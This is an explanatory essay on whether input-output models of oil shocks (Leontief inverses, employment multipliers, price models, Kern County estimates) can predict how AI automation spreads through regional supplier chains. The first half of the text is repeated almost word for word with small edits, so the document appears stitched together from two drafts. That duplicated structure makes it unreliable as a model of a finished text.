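# Whether input-output models of oil shocks can predict how AI automation spreads through regional supplier chains

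## Input-output tables, multipliers and the automation of tasks

Input-output analysis traces how a change in one industry reaches others through what they buy and sell. Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s and 1940s with tables of the US economy for 1919, 1929 and 1939, and Walter Isard adapted it to single regions in 1951. Planners now use it to estimate, for example, how many jobs an area loses when a military base closes. *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. Input-Output Accounts* (Horowitz and Planting, 2006) describes how US agencies and private organisations used it in the 1970s and 1980s to estimate the effects of petroleum shortages and price rises on production, commuting and consumer spending. Economists also use it to explain why oil matters so much in places where few people work in the industry. *Employment, Input-Output Linkages, and the Energy Transition in California's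 Top Oil-Producing Region* (Ryan and Michieka, 2026) applies it to a county where fossil-fuel extraction employs under 2 percent of workers but the oil market accounts for 11 percent of the variation in employment growth.

When an employer automates part of its work with AI, the effects, like those of an oil shock, may spread to its suppliers, the firms that buy from it and the shops where its staff spend their wages. An input-output model records who buys what from whom, so it is an obvious candidate for predicting the size of these effects. Whether it can predict them depends on which quantities it holds constant and which of those AI changes.

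### Reading the table

An input-output table has a row for each industry's sales and a column for its purchases. Horowitz and Planting, writing for new staff at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), compare the columns to recipes. The bakery column, for example, lists the dollar value of the flour, eggs and yeast that go into baked goods.

This example uses an invented region with three industries: exporters, which sell all their output outside the region; services, which include accountants and cleaners; and trade and transport, which covers shops, warehouses and hauliers. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

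| Seller | Bought by exporters | Bought by services | Bought by trade and transport | Final demand | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Services | 200 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 500 |
| Trade and transport | 100 | 50 | 0 | 480 | 630 |
| Wages, profits, taxes and goods from outside | 700 | 450 | 630 | | |
| Total outlays | 1,000 | 500 | 630 | | |

The services row shows sales of $200m to exporters and $300m to final demand, for a total of $500m. Final demand means purchases by households, governments, investors and buyers outside the region, rather than by local industries for use in production. The exporters' column shows that they spend $200m on services, $100m on trade and transport, and $700m on everything else. The $700m includes materials from outside the region, because they support no local supplier. In a regional table, such imports often account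 for much of the spending. *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (Owusu-Obeng, Miller and colleagues, 2025) treats spending on solar panels as wholly lost to the host county, and spending on mowing around the panels as wholly local.

Divide an entry in a column by the buying industry's total output and the result is an input coefficient: the amount of one industry's product that another industry uses per unit of its own output. In symbols,

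aᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / xⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what industry j buys from industry i, and xⱼ is the output of j. Exporters therefore have a coefficient of 0.20 for services and 0.10 for trade and transport. Services have a coefficient of 0.10 for trade and transport, which itself buys nothing from local industries.

The model converts output into jobs using a labour coefficient, the number of jobs an industry uses per unit of output. Suppose $1m of output takes 2 jobs among exporters, 8 in services and 10 in trade and transport. The region then has 2,000 export jobs, 4,000 service jobs and 6,300 in trade and transport. Exporters produce nearly half of the region's output with about a sixth of its workers, as is roughly true of many oil regions.

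### Rounds of purchases

Total output has to cover what industries buy from each other plus what final demand takes. If A is the grid of input coefficients, x the list of outputs and f the list of final demands, then

x = Ax + f.

Now let final demand change by Δf. Output must change by Δf straight away. Producing that extra output takes inputs worth AΔf, the suppliers of those inputs need inputs of their own worth A²Δf, and so on up the chain:

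Δx = Δf + AΔf + A²Δf + A³Δf + …

The sum has a short form. Call I + A + A² + … by the name S, where I is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1). Multiply S by (I − A) and every term cancels except I, so S must equal (I − A)⁻¹. This is the Leontief inverse, which gives the total output, direct and indirect, that each industry must produce per unit of final demand. The full solution is

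x = (I − A)⁻¹f.

The rounds must shrink for the sum to be finite. *Upstreamness and downstreamness in input-output analysis from local and aggregate information* (2020) gives the formal condition that the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. In practice, this holds when every industry spends some of each dollar on things other than local industries' products, such as wages.

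When industries buy from each other, the rounds of purchases can continue for a long time. In their standard textbook, Miller and Blair work through an economy in which agriculture and manufacturing each buy inputs from themselves and each other. Final demand is $600 for agriculture and $1,500 for manufactures. The first round of inputs adds $465 to agricultural output and $195 to manufacturing output, the second adds $118.50 and $102.75, and by the fourth round each addition is below $14. Total output comes to $1,247.52 for agriculture and $1,841.58 for manufacturing. The Leontief inverse gives the same totals in one step.

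The additions can be large in real economies. Horowitz and Planting report that a $20,000 car sold to a US buyer in 1997 required about $53,000 of output across all domestic industries, including $8,700 from parts makers and $20 from livestock farms. The $53,000 counts the same value several times because the price of a finished car includes the price of its parts. In 2009, BEA stopped using the word "multiplier" for these national figures, partly to keep readers from confusing them with macroeconomists' multipliers, which measure the effect of government spending on GDP.

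The invented region has no circles, so its rounds end quickly. Let export demand fall by $100m:

| Change ($m of output) | Exporters | Services | Trade and transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost export sales | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Exporters cut their purchases | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Services cut their purchases | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | −100 | −20 | −12 |
| Jobs per $1m | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Jobs lost | 200 | 160 | 120 |

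The last row uses the jobs formula ΔL = ℓ(I − A)⁻¹Δf, where (I − A)⁻¹Δf gives each industry's change in output and ℓ lists the labour coefficients, or jobs per unit of output. The region loses 480 jobs, 200 of them among exporters. The employment multiplier is the total number of jobs gained or lost in the region for each job gained or lost in the industry first hit, which here is 480/200 = 2.4. This calculation from final demand to output and jobs, with all coefficients fixed, is called the quantity model.

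The employment multiplier of 2.4 is much larger than the output multiplier, which is only 1.32 ($132m of lost output for $100m of lost exports). The difference comes from the labour coefficients, because suppliers employ four or five times as many people per dollar of output as exporters do. If exporters needed 8 jobs per $1m of output instead of 2, the same shock would eliminate 800 export jobs and the same 280 jobs elsewhere, and the employment multiplier would fall to 1.35 with no change in purchases between industries. A high employment multiplier can therefore mean either dense local supply links or just a capital-intensive industry at the start of the chain.

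Economists call the loss of the 200 export jobs the direct effect and the loss of the 280 supplier jobs the indirect effect. A further loss, the induced effect, would follow when laid-off workers spend less in local shops and restaurants. Leontief considered this effect from the start, and one of his illustrations was a rise in car sales in New York that increases the demand for groceries in Detroit. The multiplier of 2.4 excludes the induced effect because the example treats household spending as part of final demand and holds it constant. Bess and Ambargis (2011), in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, call a multiplier without induced effects Type I and one with them Type II. To calculate a Type II multiplier, the analyst treats households as another industry in the table, which sells labour and buys consumer goods.

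Bess and Ambargis explain that both figures assume that firms use inputs, including labour, in constant proportions, that prices stay fixed, and that spare workers and capacity are available at the going rate. In one of their examples, an amusement park installs a new rollercoaster and sells more tickets without hiring anyone, where a standard multiplier would predict new jobs. Since most of these assumptions push the estimate up, many analysts treat the results as upper bounds. The equations also do not specify whether the adjustment takes six months or five years. The input proportions can also be out of date. The regional multipliers that BEA offered in mid-2026 combined 2024 regional data with national input-output data from 2017, several years before firms began to use large language models at work.

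### The price model

The columns of the table support a second calculation. An industry's revenue pays for its inputs and for everything in the bottom row, so its price per unit must equal the cost of its inputs plus its other payments per unit, vⱼ:

pⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ + vⱼ, which solves to p = v(I − A)⁻¹

with p and v written as rows. This is the price model, and it turns a change in one industry's costs into changes in the prices of all industries that use its product. Oosterhaven, in *Price re-interpretations of the basic IO quantity models*, calls it the cost-push price model.

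In this example, every price in the region starts at $1, and more expensive fuel from outside the region adds 10 cents to the cost of a unit of trade and transport. Service firms buy a tenth of a unit for each unit they produce, so their price rises by 1 cent. Exporters pay 1 cent more for their own transport and 0.2 cents more for services, so their price rises by 1.2 cents. This is 10 cents times 0.12, the entry of the Leontief inverse that measures how much trade and transport goes into a unit of exports, directly and through services. Multiplying $100m of lost exports by the same entry gave the $12m of lost trade and transport.

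Demand changes travel upstream to an industry's suppliers, while cost changes travel downstream to its customers. In their basic form, the two calculations are also separate. The price model does not include any response of quantities to prices, so the 1.2-cent rise has no effect on how much anyone buys from the exporters. Leaving out that response may do little harm when the shock is a small rise in fuel costs, but it is a serious gap for AI automation, which appeals to firms because it makes some work much cheaper.

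### Fixed quantities and fixed expenditure shares

The assumption of "fixed shares" in input-output models can mean two things, and the difference matters once prices change.

Leontief's own assumption concerns physical quantities. Miller and Blair write it as a production function,

xⱼ = min(z₁ⱼ/a₁ⱼ, z₂ⱼ/a₂ⱼ, …, zₙⱼ/aₙⱼ),

which means that the scarcest input sets the output. Four tyres and one steering wheel make a car, and extra tyres are useless without extra steering wheels. If tyres get cheaper, the carmaker still buys four.

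Most recent theory of production networks starts instead from the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a fixed power:

yⱼ = (constant) × Lⱼ^αⱼ × z₁ⱼ^a₁ⱼ × z₂ⱼ^a₂ⱼ × … × zₙⱼ^aₙⱼ

with Lⱼ for labour, αⱼ for its exponent, and exponents that add up to 1. A firm that minimises costs under this function spends a constant fraction of its revenue on each input. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi (2019), in *Production Networks*, derive the quantity it orders as zᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼpⱼyⱼ/pᵢ, so a cheaper input means a larger order. Here aᵢⱼ is an expenditure share, the fraction of a buyer's costs spent on one input. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) makes the same point about technical change: because the exponents are fixed numbers, the shares stay the same even as productivity changes.

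Suppose the price of services in the example region halves and exporters go on producing 1,000 units, selling at cost.

| | Before | Fixed quantities (Leontief) | Fixed expenditure shares (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services used per unit of exports | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Services as a share of exporters' costs | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Exporters' cost per unit | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.87 |

Service firms sell exporters 200 units under one rule and about 348 under the other. Any forecast of service jobs inherits that gap.

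A single year's table cannot show which rule is right, because statisticians keep the accounts in dollars, and if every price starts at $1, the physical coefficient and the expenditure share are the same number. *Productivity propagation with networks transformation* (2019) distinguishes them by defining the cost share as price times quantity of the input, divided by price times quantity of the output. If that share stays constant while relative prices change, the physical coefficient must have changed. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change. It is 0 for Leontief and 1 for Cobb-Douglas, but actual industries need not have either value. *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition*, a model of the shift to clean energy, is one of several recent works in which the physical coefficients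 adjust to prices.

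## Input-output tables, multipliers and the automation of tasks

Input-output analysis traces how a change in one industry reaches others through what they buy and sell. Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s and 1940s with tables of the US economy for 1919, 1929 and 1939, and Walter Isard adapted it to single regions in 1951. Planners now use it to estimate, for example, how closing a military base affects the surrounding area. In the 1970s and 1980s, US agencies and private organisations used it to estimate how petroleum shortages and price rises would affect production, commuting and consumer spending (Horowitz and Planting, 2006, *Concepts and Methods of the U.S. Input-Output Accounts*). Economists also use it to explain why oil matters so much in places where few people work in the industry. Ryan and Michieka (2026), in *Employment, Input-Output Linkages, and the Energy Transition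 in California's Top Oil-Producing Region*, apply it to a county where fossil-fuel extraction employs under 2 percent of workers but the oil market accounts for 11 percent of the variation in employment growth.

Artificial intelligence raises a similar question. When an employer hands part of its work to software, the effects may reach its suppliers, the firms that buy from it and the shops where its staff spend their wages. An input-output model already lists who buys what from whom, so it is an obvious candidate for predicting the size of those effects. Whether it can predict them depends on which quantities it holds constant and which of those AI changes.

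### Reading the table

An input-output table has one row and one column for each industry. A row lists an industry's sales and a column lists its purchases. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US national accounts. Writing for its new staff, Horowitz and Planting compare the table to a set of recipes. The column for bakeries gives the dollars of flour, eggs and yeast that go into baked goods.

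An invented region has three industries. Exporters sell all their output outside the region. The service industry consists of firms such as accountants and cleaners, and the trade and transport industry consists of shops, warehouses and hauliers. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Seller | Bought by exporters | Bought by services | Bought by trade and transport | Final demand | Total output |
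|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Services | 200 | 0 | 0 | 300 | 500 |
| Trade and transport | 100 | 50 | 0 | 480 | 630 |
| Wages, profits, taxes and goods from outside | 700 | 450 | 630 | | |
| Total outlays | 1,000 | 500 | 630 | | |

The services row shows sales of $200m to exporters and $300m to final demand, for a total of $500m. Final demand means purchases by households, governments, investors and buyers outside the region, rather than by local industries for use in production. The exporters' column shows spending of $200m on services, $100m on trade and transport, and $700m on everything else. The last sum includes materials from outside the region because they support no local supplier. The local share of a purchase varies widely by product. *Optimizing Utility-Scale Solar Siting for Local Economic Benefits and Regional Decarbonization* (Owusu-Obeng,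 Miller and colleagues, 2025) treats spending on solar panels as wholly lost to the county that hosts them, and spending on mowing around the panels as wholly local.

Divide an entry in a column by the buying industry's total output and the result is an input coefficient: the amount of one industry's product that another industry uses per unit of its own output. In symbols,

aᵢⱼ = zᵢⱼ / xⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what industry j buys from industry i, and xⱼ is the output of j. Exporters therefore have a coefficient of 0.20 for services and 0.10 for trade and transport. Services have a coefficient of 0.10 for trade and transport, which itself buys nothing from local industries.

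A labour coefficient, the number of jobs an industry needs per unit of output, converts output into jobs. If $1m of output takes 2 jobs among exporters, 8 in services and 10 in trade and transport, the region has 2,000 export jobs, 4,000 service jobs and 6,300 in trade and transport. Exporters then produce nearly half of the region's output with about a sixth of its workers.

### Rounds of purchases

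Total output has to cover what industries buy from each other plus what final demand takes. If A is the grid of input coefficients, x the list of outputs and f the list of final demands, then

x = Ax + f.

Now let final demand change by Δf. Output must change by Δf straight away. Producing that extra output takes inputs worth AΔf, the suppliers of those inputs need inputs of their own worth A²Δf, and so on up the chain:

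Δx = Δf + AΔf + A²Δf + A³Δf + …

The sum has a short form. Write S for I + A + A² + …, where I is the identity matrix (the matrix version of the number 1). Multiply S by (I − A) and every term cancels except I, so S must equal (I − A)⁻¹. This is the Leontief inverse, which gives the total output, direct and indirect, that each industry must produce per unit of final demand. The full solution is

x = (I − A)⁻¹f.

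The sum is finite only if the rounds shrink. *Upstreamness and downstreamness in input-output analysis from local and aggregate information* (2020) gives the formal condition that the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. In practice, this holds when every industry spends part of each dollar on wages or other things it doesn't buy from local industries.

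When industries buy from each other, the rounds of purchases can continue for a long time. In the field's standard textbook, Miller and Blair work through an economy in which agriculture and manufacturing each buy from themselves and from each other. Final demand is $600 for agriculture and $1,500 for manufactures. The first round of inputs adds $465 to agricultural output and $195 to manufacturing output, the second adds $118.50 and $102.75, and by the fourth round both additions are below $14. Total output comes to $1,247.52 for agriculture and $1,841.58 for manufacturing, the same result the Leontief inverse gives in one step.

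Horowitz and Planting report that a $20,000 car required about $53,000 of output across all US industries in 1997, including $8,700 from parts makers and $20 from livestock farms. The $53,000 counts the same value several times, because the price of a finished car includes the price of its parts. BEA dropped the word "multiplier" from these national tables in 2009 because the figures differ so much from the multipliers macroeconomists use to measure how government stimulus affects GDP.

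The invented region has no circles, so its rounds end quickly. Let export demand fall by $100m:

| Change ($m of output) | Exporters | Services | Trade and transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost export sales | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Exporters cut their purchases | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| Services cut their purchases | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | −100 | −20 | −12 |
| Jobs per $1m | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Jobs lost | 200 | 160 | 120 |

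The job losses in the last row come from the formula ΔL = ℓ(I − A)⁻¹Δf, where ℓ is the list of labour coefficients, or jobs per unit of output. The formula multiplies each industry's change in output by its labour coefficient and adds the results. The region loses 480 jobs, 200 of them among exporters. The employment multiplier is the total number of jobs gained or lost in the region for each job gained or lost in the industry first hit, which here is 480/200 = 2.4. This calculation from final demand to output and jobs, with all coefficients fixed, is called the quantity model.

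Purchases from suppliers explain only part of the employment multiplier of 2.4. Losing $100m of exports reduces total output by $132m, a ratio of 1.32. The rest of the multiplier comes from the labour coefficients. Exporters employ 2 people per $1m of output, and their suppliers employ four or five times as many. If exporters employed 8 people per $1m instead, the same shock would eliminate 800 export jobs and the same 280 jobs elsewhere, and the multiplier would drop to 1.35 without any change in who buys from whom. A high employment multiplier can therefore result from dense local supply links, or just from an industry with few workers at the start of the chain.

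Economists call the loss of the 200 export jobs the direct effect and the loss of the 280 supplier jobs the indirect effect. A further loss, the induced effect, would follow when laid-off workers spend less in local shops and restaurants. *Production Networks* (Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2019) quotes a 1941 passage in which Leontief describes a similar effect, where a rise in car sales in New York increases the demand for groceries in Detroit. The multiplier of 2.4 excludes induced effects because the example holds household spending constant as part of final demand. *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* (Bess and Ambargis, 2011) calls a multiplier without induced effects Type I and one with them Type II. To calculate a Type II multiplier, the analyst moves households into the table as if they were an industry that sells labour and buys consumer goods.

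Bess and Ambargis explain that both figures depend on several assumptions: firms use inputs, including labour, in constant proportions, prices do not change, and spare workers and capacity are available at the going rate. The equations also don't specify whether the adjustment takes six months or five years. In one of their examples, an amusement park installs a new rollercoaster and sells more tickets without necessarily hiring anyone, although a standard multiplier would predict new jobs. Since many of these assumptions push the estimate up, many analysts treat the results as upper bounds. The data on input proportions also become outdated. The regional multipliers that BEA offered in mid-2026 combined 2024 regional data with national input-output data from 2017, several years before firms began to use chatbots at work.

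### The price model

The columns of the table support another calculation. An industry's revenue pays for its inputs and for everything in the bottom row, so its price per unit must equal the cost of its inputs plus its other payments per unit, vⱼ:

pⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢaᵢⱼ + vⱼ, which solves to p = v(I − A)⁻¹

with p and v as rows. This is the price model, and it turns a change in one industry's costs into changes in the prices of all industries that use its product. Oosterhaven, in *Price re-interpretations of the basic IO quantity models*, calls it the cost-push price model.

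Suppose every price in the region starts at $1, and more expensive fuel from outside adds 10 cents to the cost of a unit of trade and transport. Service firms buy a tenth of a unit of trade and transport for each unit they produce, so their price rises by 1 cent. Exporters pay 1 cent more for their own transport and 0.2 cents more for services, so their price rises by 1.2 cents. This is the 10 cents multiplied by 0.12, the same entry of the Leontief inverse that turned $100m of lost exports into $12m of lost trade and transport. The entry measures how much transport goes into exports, directly and through services.

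Demand changes, however, travel upstream to an industry's suppliers, while cost changes travel downstream to its customers. The basic quantity and price models are also separate. Quantities in the price model do not respond to prices, so the 1.2-cent rise has no effect on how much anyone buys from the exporters. This omission may matter little for a small rise in fuel costs, but it is a serious gap for a technology whose appeal is that it makes some work much cheaper.

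### Fixed quantities and fixed expenditure shares

People who say that input-output models assume "fixed shares" can mean either of two things, and the difference matters as soon as prices move.

Leontief's own assumption concerns physical quantities. Miller and Blair write it as a production function,

xⱼ = min(z₁ⱼ/a₁ⱼ, z₂ⱼ/a₂ⱼ, …, zₙⱼ/aₙⱼ),

which means that the scarcest input sets the output. Four tyres and one steering wheel go into a car, and extra tyres are useless without extra steering wheels. If tyres get cheaper, the carmaker still buys four.

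Much of the recent theory of production networks starts instead from the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a fixed power and multiplies the results. A firm that minimises costs under this function spends a constant fraction of its revenue on each input. This fraction, called the expenditure share, equals the input's exponent. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi show that the quantity ordered is the exponent times the firm's revenue, divided by the input's price, so a firm with the same revenue orders more of an input when its price falls. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) notes that expenditure shares stay the same even as productivity changes.

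Suppose the price of services in the example region halves and exporters go on producing 1,000m units, selling at cost.

| | Before | Fixed quantities (Leontief) | Fixed expenditure shares (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services used per unit of exports | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Services as a share of exporters' costs | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Exporters' cost per unit | $1.00 | $0.90 | $0.87 |

Service firms sell exporters 200m units under Leontief's rule and about 348m under Cobb-Douglas. Any forecast of service jobs inherits that gap.

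A single year's table cannot show which rule is right, because it records dollar values, and if every price starts at $1, the quantity coefficient equals the expenditure share. *Productivity propagation with networks transformation* (2019) distinguishes the two by defining the cost share as the price times quantity of the input, divided by the price times quantity of the output. If that share stays constant while relative prices change, the physical coefficient must have changed. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between inputs when relative prices change. It is 0 for Leontief and 1 for Cobb-Douglas, but actual industries can have other values. In *Labour reallocation and production-network recomposition in the green transition* (2026), for instance, the physical coefficients vary over time as firms respond to prices. *Rigidity and default in production networks*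 (Como, Fagnani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Cobb-Douglas function but makes firms order their inputs before they know how productive they will be, so the orders cannot respond when the shock arrives.

The choice between the two rules does not matter for the export shock. Carvalho and Tahbaz-Salehi show that in a Cobb-Douglas economy with labour as the only primary input, a change in demand does not change relative prices. With prices unchanged, a constant expenditure share implies a constant quantity, so both rules predict the same purchases from suppliers. Automation lowers costs, which changes relative prices, so the two rules predict different purchases.

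### Jobs as bundles of tasks

A labour coefficient measures how many people an industry needs, but not what they do. Input-output analysts can also divide the workforce by occupation. In an example from Miller and Blair, engineers make up 80 percent of the manufacturing workforce and bankers the other 20 percent, and those proportions hold at every level of output. Modelling automation requires a finer unit than the occupation.

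Economists who study automation use the task as their unit of analysis. A job usually combines several tasks, as *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) puts it, and an occupation combines jobs with different mixes of tasks. A bookkeeper may enter invoices, chase late payers and answer an auditor's questions. Software that reads invoices takes over the first of these tasks. Task displacement is the transfer of a task from workers to machines or software. The bookkeeper's job may survive with a different mix of tasks, or a firm with ten bookkeepers may need only seven.

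Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, sets out the standard model. Each product requires a set of tasks, and firms assign each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. A new technology lets machines or software do tasks that only people could do before. Workers lose those tasks, which lowers the demand for labour. But production also gets cheaper, and cheaper production lets output grow, which raises the demand for labour in the tasks that people still do. At given wages, and for small changes, the size of this productivity gain is roughly

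fall in unit cost = labour's share of costs × share of labour's tasks automated × saving per automated task.

If labour accounts for 60 percent of costs and software takes over a tenth of its tasks at a saving of 30 percent, unit costs fall by 1.8 percent. If the saving is only 5 percent, they fall by 0.3 percent. The workers lose a tenth of their tasks in both cases. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" for technologies that replace people without making anything much cheaper, as in the second case. In the model, displaced workers can end up with lower wages and less employment only if the savings are small and the workers cannot move easily to other tasks.

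Other changes can partly offset the displacement of workers. New products and new tasks create work, and some investment displaces nobody, as when a firm replaces an old crane with a faster one. Firms that automate may also grow, because lower costs attract customers. Restrepo warns against concluding much from this growth, since some of it comes at the expense of rivals.

The size of the offset for AI is an open question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of task-level studies found productivity gains usually of 20 to 60 percent in controlled settings, and of 15 to 30 percent in most workplace experiments. With such gains, firms may hire if customers want enough extra output, but otherwise they can produce the same amount with fewer people.

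In the version of the task model that Restrepo presents, firms use labour and capital but buy no materials or services from other industries, so the model can't show how automation affects suppliers. Leontief's model includes suppliers but fixes the number of jobs per unit of output, which automation changes. When a local employer hands tasks to AI, can the input-output equations, modified as needed, still predict how many jobs its suppliers, its customers and the rest of the region will gain or lose?

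## How an oil shock reaches other local jobs

Kern County, at the southern end of California's Central Valley, produces more than 70 percent of the state's oil, but extraction employs fewer than one in fifty of the county's workers. Ryan and Michieka estimate that the county would now have 6.4 percent fewer jobs without the influence of the world oil market. That is more than three times the number of jobs in extraction, so most of the effect must fall on people who don't work in oil.

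The 6.4 percent figure comes from a statistical model of monthly data. Input-output links are a theory, added afterwards, of why the effect is so large. The theory matters more than the number for applying such a model to AI, because only the mechanism could carry over to a different kind of shock.

### Telling oil shocks apart

The price of oil is a poor guide to which kind of shock has hit an oil region. It can rise because a war stops tankers, because the world economy is booming, or because buyers stock up for fear of a shortage, and these causes affect local jobs differently. In 2009 the economist Lutz Kilian published a method for separating these causes. Ryan and Michieka (2025), in *Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike*, reproduced his results, extended the data to January 2025 and applied the method to Kern.

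The method is a structural vector autoregression. A vector autoregression predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them. Kilian uses three monthly series: the growth of world crude production, an index of world economic activity based on cargo shipping rates, and the inflation-adjusted price of oil. Each equation uses the previous 24 months of data, and the difference between the actual and predicted values is that month's surprise.

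The surprises are tangled together, since a boom raises both shipping rates and the oil price. Kilian untangles them with assumptions about what can happen within a single month. Oil production does not respond to demand that fast, because changing output is costly and producers plan around medium-run expectations. Precautionary buying and other demand specific to oil does not affect world economic activity that fast either. The price responds to everything at once. If u is a surprise and ε is the underlying shock, then

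u(production) = b₁₁ε(supply)

u(activity) = b₂₁ε(supply) + b₂₂ε(aggregate demand)

u(price) = b₃₁ε(supply) + b₃₂ε(aggregate demand) + b₃₃ε(oil-specific demand)

These equations can be solved in order from the top. Suppose that in some month production matches the forecast, activity is stronger than forecast and the price is 5 percent above forecast. Because production matches the forecast, there is no supply shock, so the surprise in activity comes entirely from aggregate demand. If a demand shock of that size normally raises the price by 3 percent in the same month, oil-specific demand accounts for the remaining 2 percentage points.

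The results are only as reliable as the timing assumptions. Diego Känzig, another economist, instead isolates supply shocks using price movements in short windows around OPEC meetings. The St. Louis Fed's *Employment Fluctuations and the World Oil Market* explains that these shocks account for a very small fraction of oil price movements but are a fairly pure measure of supply. Kilian's method covers all the price movements but requires stronger assumptions.

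To get from the world market to Kern, Ryan and Michieka regress the county's monthly employment growth on the current value and the previous 12 values of each shock:

kₜ = κ + ψ₀εₜ + ψ₁εₜ₋₁ + … + ψ₁₂εₜ₋₁₂ + eₜ

Each ψ measures how employment growth responds a given number of months after the shock, and the running sum of the ψs is the effect on the level of employment. The local data start in 1990. All three shocks in the table tend to raise the price of oil.

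| Shock | Employment in Kern | Unemployment rate in Kern |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption to world oil supply | Rises at once | No significant change |
| Stronger world economy | Little change at first, then a rise that is only weakly significant | Falls at once, significantly so after two months |
| More oil-specific demand | Rises at once and keeps rising, clearly significant by month seven | Falls, significantly so after about nine months |

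The supply disruption lowers US GDP but adds jobs in Kern, because producers that still have oil to sell get a better price for it. A forecaster who knew only that oil prices had risen could not predict how quickly Kern would gain, or whether employment or unemployment would improve first.

Ryan and Michieka call these results suggestive evidence that Kern depends on oil, and warn that a backward-looking model like this will not predict abrupt change well.

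### What the Kern figures measure

The 2026 study models the oil market and Kern's employment together, using monthly job counts from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages. It attributes 11 percent of the variance in the county's employment growth to the oil market and the rest to everything else. The 11 percent is a share of that variance, not of the county's jobs.

Even so, 11 percent is a lot for such a small industry. If only oil jobs responded to the oil market, their growth would have to vary about 17 times as much as the county's (the square root of 0.11 is 0.33, and 0.33 divided by a 2 percent share of employment is about 17). In a county where monthly job growth typically strays half a point from its average, oil job growth would typically have to stray about 8 points. That is hard to believe, so this figure also implies that other jobs move with oil.

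Ryan and Michieka offer a network of input-output linkages as the explanation, and such a network could certainly produce effects of this size. In the invented region, each lost export job led to the loss of another 1.4 jobs.

But the 11 percent and 6.4 percent figures could be exactly right even if the network theory is wrong. They measure how county employment moves with the oil market, and a new job at a pump-repair firm counts the same as one at a restaurant or a school. In Kern, oil prices could plausibly affect school jobs through property taxes. According to Resources, oil and gas property has made up over 30 percent of the county's assessed property value, and the valuations depend on oil futures prices. A higher oil price can therefore raise property tax revenue and pay for public employees without any oil company buying anything from a local supplier.

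Testing the network itself requires comparing industries with strong and weak links to oil. Linn (2009), in *Why Do Oil Shocks Matter?*, did this for US manufacturing. He split the change in each industry's value added into three parts: the rise in its own energy costs, the rise in the price of materials from energy-intensive suppliers, and the loss of sales to energy-intensive customers. The price model covers the rise in materials prices, and the quantity model covers the lost sales. Linn argues that links between industries did much to amplify the oil shocks that hit the US economy between the Second World War and the 1980s. This is better evidence for a network than any county total, but it concerns factories that use energy, while Kern's gains come from selling it.

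### A multiplier for the same county

*Fueling Kern County*, by Michieka and Gearhart, provides a conventional multiplier estimate for Kern. It uses 2023 data and IMPLAN, a widely used software package built on regional input-output tables. The organisation Californians for Energy and Science supported the work. Michieka also co-wrote the statistical estimate for Kern.

| | Jobs | Output ($m) | Jobs per $1m of output |
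|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (oil industry) | 7,188 | 8,417 | 0.9 |
| Indirect (suppliers) | 4,163 | 1,304 | 3.2 |
| Induced (household spending) | 3,800 | 654 | 5.8 |
| Total | 15,151 | 10,375 | |

The employment multiplier is 15,151/7,188, or 2.1, but the output multiplier is only 1.23. Kern's oil industry buys little locally for its size. The employment multiplier is high mainly because oil, like the exporters in the invented region, needs few workers per dollar of output.

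The multiplier also depends on which businesses the analyst counts as part of "the oil industry". For Kern, Michieka and Gearhart include refineries, pipelines and equipment makers, along with 1,194 jobs in drilling and 3,818 in support activities for oil and gas operations. Drillers and support firms supply the companies that own the oil, so their 5,012 jobs could be counted as indirect instead of direct. That would raise the multiplier from 2.1 to about 7 without changing the total number of jobs.

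A wide boundary also causes double counting. The six industries in the direct row buy from each other, and the software counts some of those purchases again as indirect effects. In the detailed results, oil activity supports 114 percent of the output of the county's drilling industry and 107 percent of the output of its pipelines, which is impossible. Nearly a fifth of all indirect and induced output is in the same six industries. Michieka and Gearhart list double counting among IMPLAN's shortcomings but do not correct the total for it.

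The multiplier and the 6.4 percent can only be compared on the same base. CSU Bakersfield puts civilian employment in Kern County at 366,300 in the fourth quarter of 2024.

| Estimate | Jobs | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|
| Oil industry's own jobs | 7,188 | 2.0% |
| Multiplier total | 15,151 | 4.1% |
| Influence of the oil market (time series) | about 23,400 | 6.4% |

The conversion is rough because civilian employment includes the self-employed, whom the payroll census leaves out. The 6.4 percent therefore probably represents somewhat fewer than 23,400 jobs. CSU Bakersfield's employment figure for the third quarter of 2025, 383,233, would give about 24,500. Either way, the time-series estimate is about 50 percent larger than the multiplier estimate.

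The two figures need not match. The multiplier figure is the number of jobs that depended on the industry's operations in 2023, assuming the industry could vanish and everything else would stay the same. The time-series figure removes the influence of the world oil market but leaves the industry in place. After several bad years for oil, a time-series calculation could show that the oil market had reduced employment in Kern, while a multiplier study of the same year would still attribute thousands of jobs to the industry.

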